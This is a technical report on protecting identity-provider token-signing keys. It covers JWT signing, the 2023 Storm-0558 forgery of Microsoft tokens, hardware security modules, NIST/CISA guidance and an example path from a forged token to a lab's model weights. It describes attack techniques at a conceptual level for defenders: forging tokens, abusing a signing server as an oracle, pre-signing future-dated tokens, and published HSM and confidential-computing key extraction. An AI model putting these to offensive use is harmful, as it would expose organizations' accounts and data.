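# Custody and Rotation of Identity Token-Signing Keys

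## How a signed token grants access, and what a stolen signing key allows

An identity provider is a system that authenticates users and programs and issues signed tokens about them. Most large organizations run or rent one so that employees can log in once and then open mail, the code repository and the cloud console without typing a password into each. A token is a short, time-limited piece of data that carries a user's identity or permissions. The identity provider signs each token with a private key, called the signing key. An application that grants access based on these tokens is called a relying party, and it checks the signature with the matching public key.

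Someone with a stolen signing key can write a token for any user and enter every application that trusts the key. Such a token is called a forged token because the identity provider never issued it, even though its signature is valid. A stolen password, by comparison, opens one account, and a second factor may still keep the thief out. Custody of the key means the arrangements that determine where the key exists, who or what can use it, and what record remains of that use. Rotation means replacing the key, either on a schedule or urgently.

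The main US government guidance is Interagency Report 8587, published in final form on 15 September 2026 by NIST, the federal standards institute, and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. Two intrusions prompted it. In 2020 attackers forged tokens after breaking into organizations' own login servers, and in 2023 others forged them with a stolen Microsoft key. An executive order gave NIST the task (gHale, 2026, *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens*), and nearly 250 public comments shaped the text (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*). Following the guidance is voluntary. The public draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*) differs from the final version on some important numbers, including how long a signing key may be used. The draft based this limit on who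 shared the key, allowing 30 days for a key that served many cloud customers, three months for a key that served one, and a year for an organization's own servers. The final version bases it on the damage a breach could do, and calls for rotation at least every 90 days for high-impact systems and within a year for the rest.

### One login, step by step

At a hypothetical AI lab, staff reach the cloud account through single sign-on. When an engineer opens the cloud console in her browser, the console has no password on file for her, so it redirects the browser to the lab's identity provider. The identity provider applies its policy for the console, which might require a password, a hardware security key and a laptop managed by the lab. Once she meets those requirements, the identity provider creates a token, signs it and sends it back through the browser. The console verifies the token, checks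 her permissions and lets her in. Galluzzo and Regenscheid divide this process into six steps and note that the order varies between systems. A program can follow the same sequence using a machine credential instead of a human login.

The usual format today is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, describe as a compact set of claims that the issuer can sign, encrypt or both. A claim is one statement about the user or about the token itself. The engineer's token, before encoding, might look like this:

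```
Header
{
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "lab-key-7"
}

Claims
{
  "iss": "lab-identity-provider",
  "sub": "employee-4417",
  "aud": "cloud-console",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "groups": ["training-infra"]
}
```

The header gives the signature algorithm and a key identifier, since a provider may use several keys. The three-letter claim names come from the JWT standard of the IETF, the body behind many internet protocols; many organizations add "groups". The two times are given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here they run from 9:00 to 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. A real issuer name is normally a full web address. The draft guidance also requires the time the user last authenticated and a unique identifier, so that nobody can replay an old token.

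Many organizations still use SAML, an older standard built on XML, in which the token goes by the name of assertion. The parts correspond closely:

| JWT field | Meaning | SAML counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| alg | signature algorithm | SignatureMethod |
| kid | which key signed | KeyInfo |
| iss | issuer | Issuer |
| sub | the user or program | Subject, with a NameID |
| aud | the intended relying party | Audience |
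| iat | time of issue | IssueInstant |
| exp | time of expiry | NotOnOrAfter |
| groups | group membership | an Attribute |

To sign the token, the identity provider encodes header and claims as text and joins them with a full stop. Call the result $m$. A hash function, SHA-256, reduces $m$ to a 256-bit digest, and a change to any character of $m$ gives a different digest. The provider pads the digest to a large number $p$ and, with the RSA algorithm that "RS256" refers to, computes the signature

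$$s = p^d \bmod n,$$

where $d$ is the private part of the key. It appends $s$ to the token. The public key consists of $n$ and a second number $e$, chosen so that raising to the power $e$ undoes raising to the power $d$. The relying party hashes and pads the text it received, computes $s^e \bmod n$, and accepts the signature if the two results match. Changing "employee-4417" to "employee-0001" changes the digest, so the old signature no longer fits, and making a new one takes $d$.

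Some systems sign tokens with a secret that both sides share, so anyone who can check a token can also forge one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this approach, though they grant that if each pair of systems has its own secret, a leak harms only that pair. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that the final report mainly covers systems with separate private and public keys.

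The relying party gets $n$ and $e$ from the provider's published key set, a list of the public keys that relying parties should currently trust. In OpenID Connect, the login protocol that uses JWTs, this list is called the JSON Web Key Set, or JWKS. SAML puts the keys in a metadata document. The relying party fetches the list over an encrypted web connection, picks the key whose identifier matches the one in the token, and usually keeps a copy for next time. Although the list contains no secrets, it must be protected from tampering, because an attacker who can add their own public key to it can sign tokens that relying parties will accept.

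Besides verifying the signature, the relying party must confirm that it trusts the issuer for this purpose, that the token's audience is the relying party itself, and that the token has not expired. It then opens its own session, typically by setting a cookie in the browser, and might not check the token again. The session can therefore continue after the token expires.

### Verification without the issuer

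The console made that check without sending the token back to the identity provider, because the token and the public key are mathematically enough to show that the token is genuine. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call this the stateless design. They describe the stateful alternative, in which applications query a server where the identity provider records every live session, as typically more secure because an administrator can revoke a session in one place. However, the stateful design has historically worked poorly in large decentralized systems, and it rarely suits logins that cross from one organization to another. A busy programming interface may also handle thousands of calls a second. Querying a central server for each call would slow them all down, and every application would go offline whenever that server failed.

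There are good engineering reasons for the stateless design, and most organizations will not give it up. But it leaves the signature as the relying party's only evidence that a login took place.

A forger presents a token directly to the relying party, bypassing the checks that the identity provider makes before signing, including the password prompt, the second factor and the rule about managed laptops. The relying party receives only the outcome of those checks. To confirm that the user presented a second factor, it usually checks for a claim in the token, and the forger can write that claim like any other. Resetting the victim's password does not stop the forger, and disabling her account at the identity provider may not either, unless the change also reaches the relying party by some other route.

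Someone who forges a token with a stolen key must still know the identifiers that the relying party expects, and gets only the access that the relying party gives to the impersonated user. The second limit is the useful one for defenders, because restricting a user's permissions also restricts anyone who impersonates that user.

### Stealing a token, stealing the key, and making the key sign

Press reports tend to call all of these token theft. They differ in how far the damage spreads and in what ends it.

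Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If malware copies the engineer's token from her laptop, or the token turns up in a log file, a thief can use it to act as her at that console until ten o'clock. The thief cannot alter the token to impersonate anyone else. The standard defense is to keep token lifetimes short. Mascellino reports that the final guidance limits access and identity tokens to an hour and forbids writing them to logs. A thief can still open a session within an hour, and a stolen refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, can last much longer.

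A stolen signing key is far worse than a stolen token. Whoever has a copy of the key can sign tokens on a private machine, for any user and any audience that trusts the key, without contacting the lab again. The one-hour limit on tokens gives little protection because the forger can sign a new one every hour. The forged tokens work until relying parties stop accepting the public key. For that to happen, the provider has to remove the key from the published key set, and then every relying party has to discard its saved copy.

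An attacker can also use a signing key without stealing it. Many providers keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and will not release the key. Some server must have permission to send it requests, and an attacker who takes over that server can get any token they choose signed. Security engineers call a signing service that can be misused this way a signing oracle. The draft guidance rightly lists "the exposure of cryptographic functions" as a threat alongside key theft, because the attacker can do nearly everything a key thief can while the access lasts.

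Recovery is different, however, because the attacker must come back for each new signature. Each request passes through equipment that can log it, and evicting the attacker stops new forgeries. Tokens signed before the eviction stay valid until they expire, and the attacker may have chosen a distant expiry date, so the defender should retire the key as well. If the defender rotates the key before evicting the attacker, the attacker can use the compromised server to get tokens signed with the new key.

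### From a forged token to a bucket of model weights

The invented lab keeps the weights of its best model in a storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and a thief would need them to run the model. An attacker with a copy of the lab's signing key would have to take several steps to reach the weights, and a different control could stop the attacker at each step.

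1. The attacker signs a token for employee-4417, with the "training-infra" group in it. This happens on the attacker's own machine, where the lab can neither see nor prevent it. The lab's chance came earlier, in how it stored the key.

2. The attacker presents the token to the cloud provider, which exchanges it for temporary credentials in a role: a set of permissions that a user takes on for a while. The lab's rule gives the role to anyone in "training-infra". A condition on the request could stop the attack here, for instance that it come from a registered device or from the lab's own network. The draft guidance recommends this kind of check in general terms, advising that systems not grant access on a token's validity alone. If the exchange succeeds, retiring the signing key does not by itself cancel the credentials.

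3. The attacker uses the role to request the weights. If the role permits an engineer to start training jobs but not to read finished weights, the attempt ends here. The lab could also demand approval from a second employee for each read. That helps only if the approval system does not rely on the same signing key, since otherwise the attacker forges the approver too.

4. The bucket has rules of its own. It can refuse every request from outside the machines that run the model. The lab can also encrypt the files and have a separate service release the decryption key only to those machines. The same caveat applies to whoever administers the service.

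5. The attacker copies the files out. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second that takes a little over two hours; if the lab caps outbound traffic at ten megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, which gives an alarm time to bring someone to look.

Proof of possession, a popular defense, works well against a stolen token but does not by itself stop a forged one. The token identifies a cryptographic key that is held on the user's device, and the relying party requires the device to prove that it has that key. A forger can put their own device's key in the token and pass the check. The check helps against forgery only if the relying party knows from another source which device belongs to the engineer. The draft describes a stricter arrangement of this kind, in which the relying party registers its own authenticator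 for each user, such as a hardware security key, and asks for it in addition to the token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few organizations to accept the inconvenience, but they keep the arrangement as an option for resources with elevated risk, which would seem to include a frontier model's weights.

The employee in this example could also be a training job or an AI agent. According to Mascellino, the final report notes that agents increasingly use signed tokens to reach systems and data, and it applies its advice to them. The stricter arrangement mostly won't work for these identities because no person is present to touch a security key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest checking instead whether the server is registered, whether the network address is on the approved list, and whether the program is behaving as it normally does.

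## The theft of a Microsoft signing key and its use in 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group read email at 22 organizations using tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Microsoft describes the group as a China-based espionage group. It called the group Storm-0558 at the time and has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

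The victims included the State Department and the Commerce Department. The group got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon. It also entered 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The owners of these accounts probably had ties to the 22 organizations. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the department's victims were helping to prepare Secretary of State Antony Blinken's upcoming trip to Beijing.

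The group's choices limited the number of victims more than the key did. According to the Board, the key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world. Microsoft believes the group was selective, weighing what it wanted to learn against the risk of detection. Microsoft says the intrusion began on 15 May, but its standard logs went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

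### A key two years past its retirement date

Microsoft runs two identity systems. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, handles personal accounts such as those for Outlook.com. The newer one, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), handles accounts that companies and governments manage. Each system has its own signing keys, and a key from one should not work in the other.

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 for its consumer system. It had automated key rotation in the enterprise system and planned to do the same for consumer keys, which staff still replaced by hand and infrequently. After a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether.

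Microsoft was due to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems delayed the key's removal. The consumer system had no automated alert for the age of active keys, so the responsible teams received no reminder that this one was overdue.

The key's age was visible from outside Microsoft. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* shows that the matching public key had a certificate valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. Wiz, a cloud security company, compared versions of the published key set and found that Microsoft did not replace this public key until sometime between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Software that verifies tokens generally uses the keys in the published set without checking whether their certificates have expired.

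Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes the stolen key as inactive. This was true only in the sense that Microsoft itself was not using the key, since relying parties still accepted its signatures.

The decision to stop rotating keys is understandable, because an outage hurts customers the same day, while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. The Board still called the decision troubling, and argued that proper rotation and alerts for aging keys would have put the 2016 key out of use before 2023. That argument seems right, but rotation may not have prevented the intrusion. Nobody knows how the group obtained the key, and if the same route was still open later, the group might have taken a newer one.

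### How a consumer key opened government mail

The key still worked for consumer mail because it was long-lived. It also worked for enterprise mail because of a separate mistake in how the mail system checked tokens, which Microsoft explained in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

In September 2018 Microsoft introduced a common endpoint, a web address that published the public keys of both identity systems. Customers wanted applications that accepted both personal and work accounts, and a single list of keys made these easier to build. With the combined list, every application also had to check a key's scope, meaning whether the key was valid for consumer or enterprise accounts, before accepting a token. Microsoft explained this requirement in its documentation, but the code library it supplied to developers verified the signature without checking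 the scope.

In 2022 the mail system's developers moved it to the common endpoint. They assumed that the library performed every necessary check, so they added none of their own. From then on, the mail system would accept a token for an enterprise user signed with a consumer key. The signature verified against a public key on the list, but the mail system did not check whether that key was allowed to sign for enterprise accounts.

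If the group stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it could not at first use the key to reach enterprise mail by this route. That became possible in 2022, when the mail team moved to the new endpoint. A 2021 assessment of the damage from a lost consumer key would therefore have been wrong by the end of 2022. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered the wider access, and suggests it may have done so by trial and error.

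Another flaw made the access easier to keep. After logging in with a forged token, the group used Outlook Web Access, the browser version of the mail service, to obtain a further token for reading mail. According to Microsoft, the group could then renew its access by presenting that token, because the function that issued it accepted its own earlier tokens in exchange for new ones.

It is harder to say how far the key reached beyond email. Wiz argued that it could sign tokens for several types of application that relied on Azure Active Directory. The Board agreed that other applications were at risk, some because they accepted personal accounts by design and others because their code did not validate tokens properly. Microsoft is confident that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online, based on its logs and its tracking of the group. That confidence may well be justified for Microsoft's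 own services, but an outside application can verify a token without contacting Microsoft, so a forged token used there may have left no trace in Microsoft's logs.

### The State Department's alert

The State Department discovered the intrusion and reported it to Microsoft. On 15 June 2023, analysts in the department's security operations center noticed anomalies in access to its mail. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named Big Yellow Taxi.

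The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to Exchange Online mailboxes. The analysts, who had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, had used the log to list every application that read mail at the department and establish how each one normally behaved. Their rules raised an alert when an application behaved differently.

This approach worked because opening mail creates a log entry even when a forged token has a valid signature. CISA later imitated the group's method of extracting email, using tokens it generated itself because it did not have the stolen key. It concluded that the group could not have avoided creating these entries.

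Detection also depended on the department's premium license, because Microsoft supplied the log only to customers who had one. Few if any of the other victims did. Even organizations with the license rarely analyzed the log in detail, because it was so large. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity on 16 June could have passed for normal. The analysts rated it a moderate event but investigated it and contacted Microsoft that Friday. By the end of the holiday weekend they had identified six compromised accounts, and they later found seven more.

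Victims without the log had much more trouble. Microsoft contacted the Commerce Department on 23 June. It at first reported that the group had taken the department's data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft turned on the detailed logging for Commerce, but this captured only new activity. Microsoft could not supply the missing history because it had never collected that data for customers without the license.

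Microsoft warned account holders by text message, email and its authenticator app, but some told the FBI that they had dismissed the warnings as possible spam. Congressman Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link in the email, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account.

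### From stolen tokens to a forged signature

Microsoft's investigators started with a more common explanation, that malware on customers' devices had copied genuine tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's initial advice and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but found nothing useful on them.

Microsoft analysts compared the credentials in the mail system with the identity system's logs and found no matching tokens, which pointed to forgery. They first considered a stolen enterprise key, but on 26 June they established that the signatures came from the 2016 consumer key.

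Fortunately for investigators, the group used a consumer key, which made its forgeries easy to identify. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any enterprise token signed with one had to be forged. After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems stopped signing anything with it, so any new signature had to be the group's work. Investigators could search the logs for the key and treat each match as an intrusion. Microsoft believes that this gave it the exact number of targeted individuals. If the group had stolen a current enterprise key, its forgeries would have carried the same key identifier as an enormous number of genuine tokens, and investigators would have needed another way to tell them apart.

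Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign tokens. On 27 June, Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in senior leadership and the board.

Microsoft closed off access in stages, because credentials obtained with a forged token can outlive the key that signed it. The company says it stopped renewing mail tokens on 26 June. The next day it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in Outlook Web Access, which ended the group's access to enterprise mail. By 29 June it had replaced the key and revoked every other consumer signing key that was valid at the time of the intrusion. On 3 July it blocked the stolen key for all affected consumer accounts, so that tokens the group already held would no longer work.

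According to the Board, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the discovery that the group was using it, so Microsoft's sequence seems more reliable. The Board also reports that the group tried and failed to make new tokens after the key was invalidated, then tried to get back into the mailboxes by phishing. In its own analysis, Microsoft mentioned only a switch to other techniques and reported no further activity involving the key.

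### The unknown cause of the theft

Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses about how the group could have obtained the key, ranging from an insider who stole it at its creation to a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer occur the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again.

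On 6 September 2023 Microsoft said it had finished its technical investigation and published an explanation. In April 2021 a consumer signing system had crashed and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that engineers use to diagnose failures. Such dumps were supposed to leave out sensitive data, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, left the key in this one, and Microsoft's scanning tools did not detect it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. The group later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft had not kept logs long enough to have a record of the theft itself, but it called this the most probable route.

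On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected important parts of this account in a note above the original post. It had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft also withdrew its statement that moving the dump was standard practice, saying only that its rules at the time had not prohibited it. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group then used the engineer's account to find it in a debugging environment.

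Microsoft had realized soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. It told the Board so in November 2023 but considered the errors "not material." The Board disagreed and kept asking when a correction would appear. For six months, customers deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud had reason to think the company had found the leak and fixed it.

There is better evidence for the intrusion into the engineer's account than for the dump. The intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes that the group compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the group captured a token and replayed it to enter the corporate network. There the group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing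 system. Microsoft judged that the group was looking for information on identity and on managing Azure, the company's cloud platform.

This is circumstantial evidence for how the group obtained the signing key. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions, and links them mainly because it knows of no other occasion on which this group entered its network. The group's interest in identity systems fits the theory, but it would also fit many others. The Board reports that industry has linked the group to two much earlier campaigns against such systems, Operation Aurora in 2009 and the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes.

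The Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group obtained the key. It also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. In the Board's view, losing a key by unknown means is far more serious than the loss alone, since the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it. Microsoft's later statements have not settled how the group obtained the key. *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft's April progress report, still refers to attack routes that "we suspect the actor used," and the company's July 2026 summaries do not name a cause.

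### Where Microsoft keeps its signing keys now

Microsoft made its first repairs within weeks. It moved its consumer signing keys into the key store that its enterprise systems already used, and isolated the systems that issue those keys more strictly from the corporate network. It updated its libraries to check key scope automatically. Its debugging rules now forbid staff to take crash dumps out of production.

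In November 2023 Microsoft announced a larger program, the Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek reported that the company planned to put its identity signing keys into hardware security modules and confidential computing, so that they would stay encrypted even during computation. Confidential computing runs code in processor-protected memory that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. By September 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, Microsoft was generating, storing and automatically rotating the keys of both identity systems in Azure Managed HSM, its hardware security module service, for its public and US government clouds.

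Microsoft then began moving the servers that sign tokens to confidential virtual machines. In April 2025 it reported that the consumer signing service was running on them and that the Entra ID service was being moved. According to figures from Microsoft's November 2025 report, about 95% of the virtual machines that sign for Entra ID were using confidential computing. It is unclear from these descriptions whether every signature takes place inside an HSM or whether the signing servers also hold keys in protected memory. The answer would affect what an attacker who broke into one of those servers could steal.

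Microsoft has also reduced the number of ways its applications check tokens. In April 2025 one standard library validated 90% of the Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications. By November Microsoft reported that its standard libraries validated more than 94%. The remainder is still a very large number of tokens, and an application with its own validation code could contain a mistake similar to the mail system's in 2022, which came from developers who misjudged what a library did for them.

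Microsoft also aims to introduce stateful validation of identity tokens and to divide signing keys more finely so that a stolen key affects fewer systems, but it has given less detail about these two related goals. In November 2025 it said that validation had high coverage for critical tokens and that it had divided many types of key, without giving percentages for either.

The theft remains unexplained partly because Microsoft did not keep its logs long enough. It now requires services to keep security logs for at least two years, and in November 2025 just over 72% of services fully complied with its standard log format. Investigators of a new theft would therefore start with far more evidence than in 2023, though perhaps not from every system they needed.

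The most recent figures cover the program as a whole. The summary of Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five of 28 objectives as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. The announcement of that report, *Securing our future* (2026), gives a figure of 98.7% for the isolation of credentials across internal boundaries, which removes secrets that would let an intruder move from one tenant or environment to another. Neither summary updates the 95% figure for the signing servers or identifies the objectives that have reached their target.

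## Keeping the key inside hardware, and what an attacker can still sign

Microsoft's move to hardware-protected signing guards against an intruder who reads a server's memory or finds a file copied from it, because a key that exists only inside an HSM is in neither place. Better hardware does little to stop an intruder who can send requests to the HSM.

### How an HSM creates and uses a key

An HSM is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case, sold as a card for a server or as a box on the network. It has its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. To create an RSA key, it draws random numbers until it has two suitable primes, multiplies them to get $n$, and computes the private number $d$. It releases $n$ and $e$, which the identity provider adds to its published key set. It keeps $d$ encrypted under a master key and erases the master key if its sensors detect someone opening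 the case.

Most HSMs accept requests through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface that attaches settings to each key. A key marked "sensitive" never leaves the device in readable form. A key marked "extractable" may leave it wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key. A token-signing key should be sensitive and not extractable. A caller can switch "extractable" off but not on again, and the device records whether the key has ever been extractable. Many HSMs also use a manufacturer's key to sign an attestation that a particular key was generated inside the device and cannot leave it. An auditor can compare that attestation with the public key in the published set.

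A key held in one HSM can still be copied to another. Providers want several HSMs to share the load and survive a failure, so manufacturers offer cloning, an encrypted transfer between devices that share a secret. An administrator who can add a device to the group can obtain a copy of the key. The draft guidance from Galluzzo and Regenscheid accordingly requires organizations to document and regularly review who may receive backup keys, and advises encrypting the backups under a key held in tamper-evident hardware.

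A token-signing key may not need a backup, because a provider that loses one can create another and publish the new public key. Losing an encryption key, by contrast, means losing the data it protects. The lab could create a different signing key in each HSM and list all the public keys, so that no private key leaves its HSM. Published key sets allow this, although some older SAML applications accept only one key.

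To get a signature, a server opens a session with the HSM and authenticates, usually with a password and often with a certificate that identifies the server. It then names the key and sends the token's digest, and the HSM returns the signature. Because users log in at all hours, the server has to hold the password itself rather than rely on an employee to type it. An attacker who takes over the server can therefore request signatures too.

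### Cheaper and faster kinds of isolation

HSMs have three main alternatives. The speeds and costs below are rough, since products vary widely.

| Method | Main ways to lose the key | RSA-2048 signatures per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Flaws in the device's software; misuse of cloning | About 1,000 to 10,000 per device | Often tens of thousands of dollars to buy |
| Embedded secure processor | Fewer defenses than an HSM and closer contact with the rest of the server | A few, for a typical security chip | A few dollars, and often already in the server |
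| Confidential virtual machine | Flaws in the signing program or the processor; physical access to memory | Close to an ordinary server, at a thousand or more per core | A modest surcharge |
| Software isolation | The operating system, administrators, crash dumps and backups | The same as an ordinary server | The least |

The usual embedded processor is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip on the server's main board. It is much too slow to sign tokens for a large organization, but it can hold the credential that the server presents to the HSM. An attacker who compromises the server then cannot copy the credential to another machine and must use it from that server.

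A confidential virtual machine keeps the key in memory that the host cannot read but the program inside the machine can. A bug that makes that program disclose its memory would therefore disclose the key, whereas the same bug in a server that calls an HSM would not. Galluzzo and Regenscheid state that confidential computing can be faster or cheaper than dedicated hardware but has a larger attack surface.

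These methods can be combined. IBM describes a sample signing server that creates keys and signs through an HSM, and can run on a regular virtual machine or in a secure enclave, a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. Even though the key is in the HSM, the enclave helps by making it harder for an intruder on the host to take over the program that has permission to sign.

### The NIST storage rules

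US federal agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could do. Mascellino reports that the final guidance requires moderate- and high-impact systems to keep signing keys in hardware-backed or isolated storage. It forbids these systems from storing the keys persistently on the servers, virtual machines or containers that use them. High-impact systems must also sign inside an isolated execution environment.

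The December 2025 draft required HSMs for high-impact systems. Moderate-impact systems could use HSMs, embedded processors or confidential computing, and low-impact systems could also use software isolation. The final rules, as Mascellino describes them, specify the required isolation instead of the device. An HSM meets that requirement, and a confidential virtual machine presumably does too.

That change suits a cloud provider that signs at enormous volume. But a ban on persistent storage does not obviously rule out loading a key into a server's memory for an hour and then discarding it. A frontier lab has little reason to use that leeway, because its signing volume is small enough for HSMs, as the figures below show, and the draft's stricter rule would remove a whole class of leaks.

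The draft also requires agencies to generate each key in a module validated under FIPS 140, the government's testing standard for cryptographic equipment, and to associate the key with its intended purpose and systems before storing it. It advises keeping an inventory of where each key is and when it is due for replacement. In an interview for Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo named protecting signing keys as the first priority. He said this includes making sure that nobody copies a key into unsecured storage and that the organization destroys old keys after rotation.

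### When the hardware itself fails

Researchers have extracted supposedly non-exportable keys in several ways, including through weaknesses in the interface. In *On the Security of PKCS #11* (2003), Jolyon Clulow showed that the standard let a single key have permission both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data. A caller with such a key could reveal a sensitive key through two permitted operations, by having the device wrap it and then decrypt the result as if it were data. The remedy is to keep the two permissions apart and to make signing keys non-extractable, so that the device will not wrap them.

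In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial devices, mostly small ones that an employee carries, and extracted protected keys from nine. Some of the nine did not enforce even the basic settings, and a caller could obtain a key marked non-extractable just by asking for it. The other eight devices offered so few functions that there was little to attack.

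An attacker may also be able to compute a private key without extracting it from the device, if the key was generated badly. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Matúš Nemec and colleagues, 2017) described such a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library chose RSA primes from a small, recognizable family, so anyone with the public key could detect the flaw and work out the private key. For a 2048-bit key, this took at most about 100 years on one processor core, or five weeks on a thousand cores. The library was in TPMs and smart cards that had passed government certification, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. Identity providers publish their public keys, so an attacker would have needed nothing more to start computing a signing key generated by this library.

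Fewer attacks on full-size HSMs have been published. At the Black Hat conference in 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of the cryptocurrency company Ledger described taking complete control of a major manufacturer's HSM without logging in. They needed only the ability to send it commands, and they could retrieve every secret inside and install altered firmware that survived updates. The manufacturer released a fix. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French company NinjaLab, recovered elliptic-curve signing keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions during signing, which required physical access to the device. The affected products included a small HSM, the YubiHSM 2. An HSM therefore needs security updates like any other computer, and only the signing servers should be able to reach it over the network.

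In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing in current Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing under $1,000, they recorded the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers recovered secret keys by looking for repeated ciphertexts during cryptographic operations.

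Those keys included some the processor uses for attestation. A key service typically releases a signing key only after a server proves, with an attestation, that it is running approved software in protected memory. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass that check. The Ethereum IPTF, a task force on privacy for institutions, similarly warns that attestation depends on the processor vendor's signing keys, so anyone who breaks those keys invalidates the check.

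TEE.fail requires an attacker to open the server and control its operating system, so a remote intruder cannot carry it out. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from what they claim to prevent. But customers often choose confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud provider's staff. It still protects a key from an administrator who has only software access, but no longer reliably protects it from a technician with access to the racks. In a May draft, NIST (2026) still recommends the technology to protect cloud AI workloads against malware and data theft, and it remains reasonable for that purpose. An HSM is the better choice for a key that gives access to everything, because its designers assumed that an attacker might have physical possession of the device.

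### What an HSM signs for an intruder

An attacker who controls the signing server does not need any of these failures, because the HSM will sign for that server anyway. If the HSM receives only a token's 256-bit digest, it cannot tell from the digest whether the token is forged. Some systems send the entire token and let the HSM compute the digest, but standard HSM software does not interpret the claims and has no staff directory or login record to check them against.

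As long as the key stays in the HSM, the attacker has to request each signature from the device, which can log the time, the caller and the key used. The log generally does not record what a token contained, so to find forgeries the lab must compare the number of signatures with its login records. The lab must also prevent the attacker from editing the log. Keyfactor's *Using Hardware Security Modules (HSMs) with PKI and Signing Solutions* describes also using HSM-protected keys to secure the audit log. This works only if the compromised server cannot sign altered log entries, so the log should go to a separate system with its own key.

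Tokens signed before the attacker is evicted remain a danger. A relying party can block long-lived ones by rejecting any token with a lifetime over an hour, but an attacker can get around that check by signing one-hour tokens with future start times. An HSM that makes 1,000 signatures a second can sign a separate token for each of the 8,760 hours in the coming year, for six different employees, in 53 seconds. Each token looks normal when its hour arrives, and works unless the lab has retired the key.

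### A signing service that writes the token itself

The best countermeasure is to stop accepting digests from the login server. In the common design, the login server writes the token and asks the HSM to sign it. The lab can instead put a small signing service between the two and give only that service the HSM credential. The login server reports that employee-4417 wants to open the cloud console and supplies evidence that she has authenticated. The signing service checks the evidence and looks up her groups in the directory. It takes the time from its own clock, sets an expiry at most an hour away, and has the HSM sign the resulting token.

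An intruder on the login server can no longer date tokens in the future or add a user to a group. Whether the intruder can still impersonate people depends on what evidence of a login the signing service requires. If the login server only has to report that the password was correct, the intruder can send the same report. A hardware security key provides much better evidence because it signs a random challenge with its own private key. If the signing service chooses the challenge and verifies the response, the login server cannot forge a valid response. For a training job or an AI agent, the equivalent evidence is a signed statement from the cloud platform identifying the machine that is making the request.

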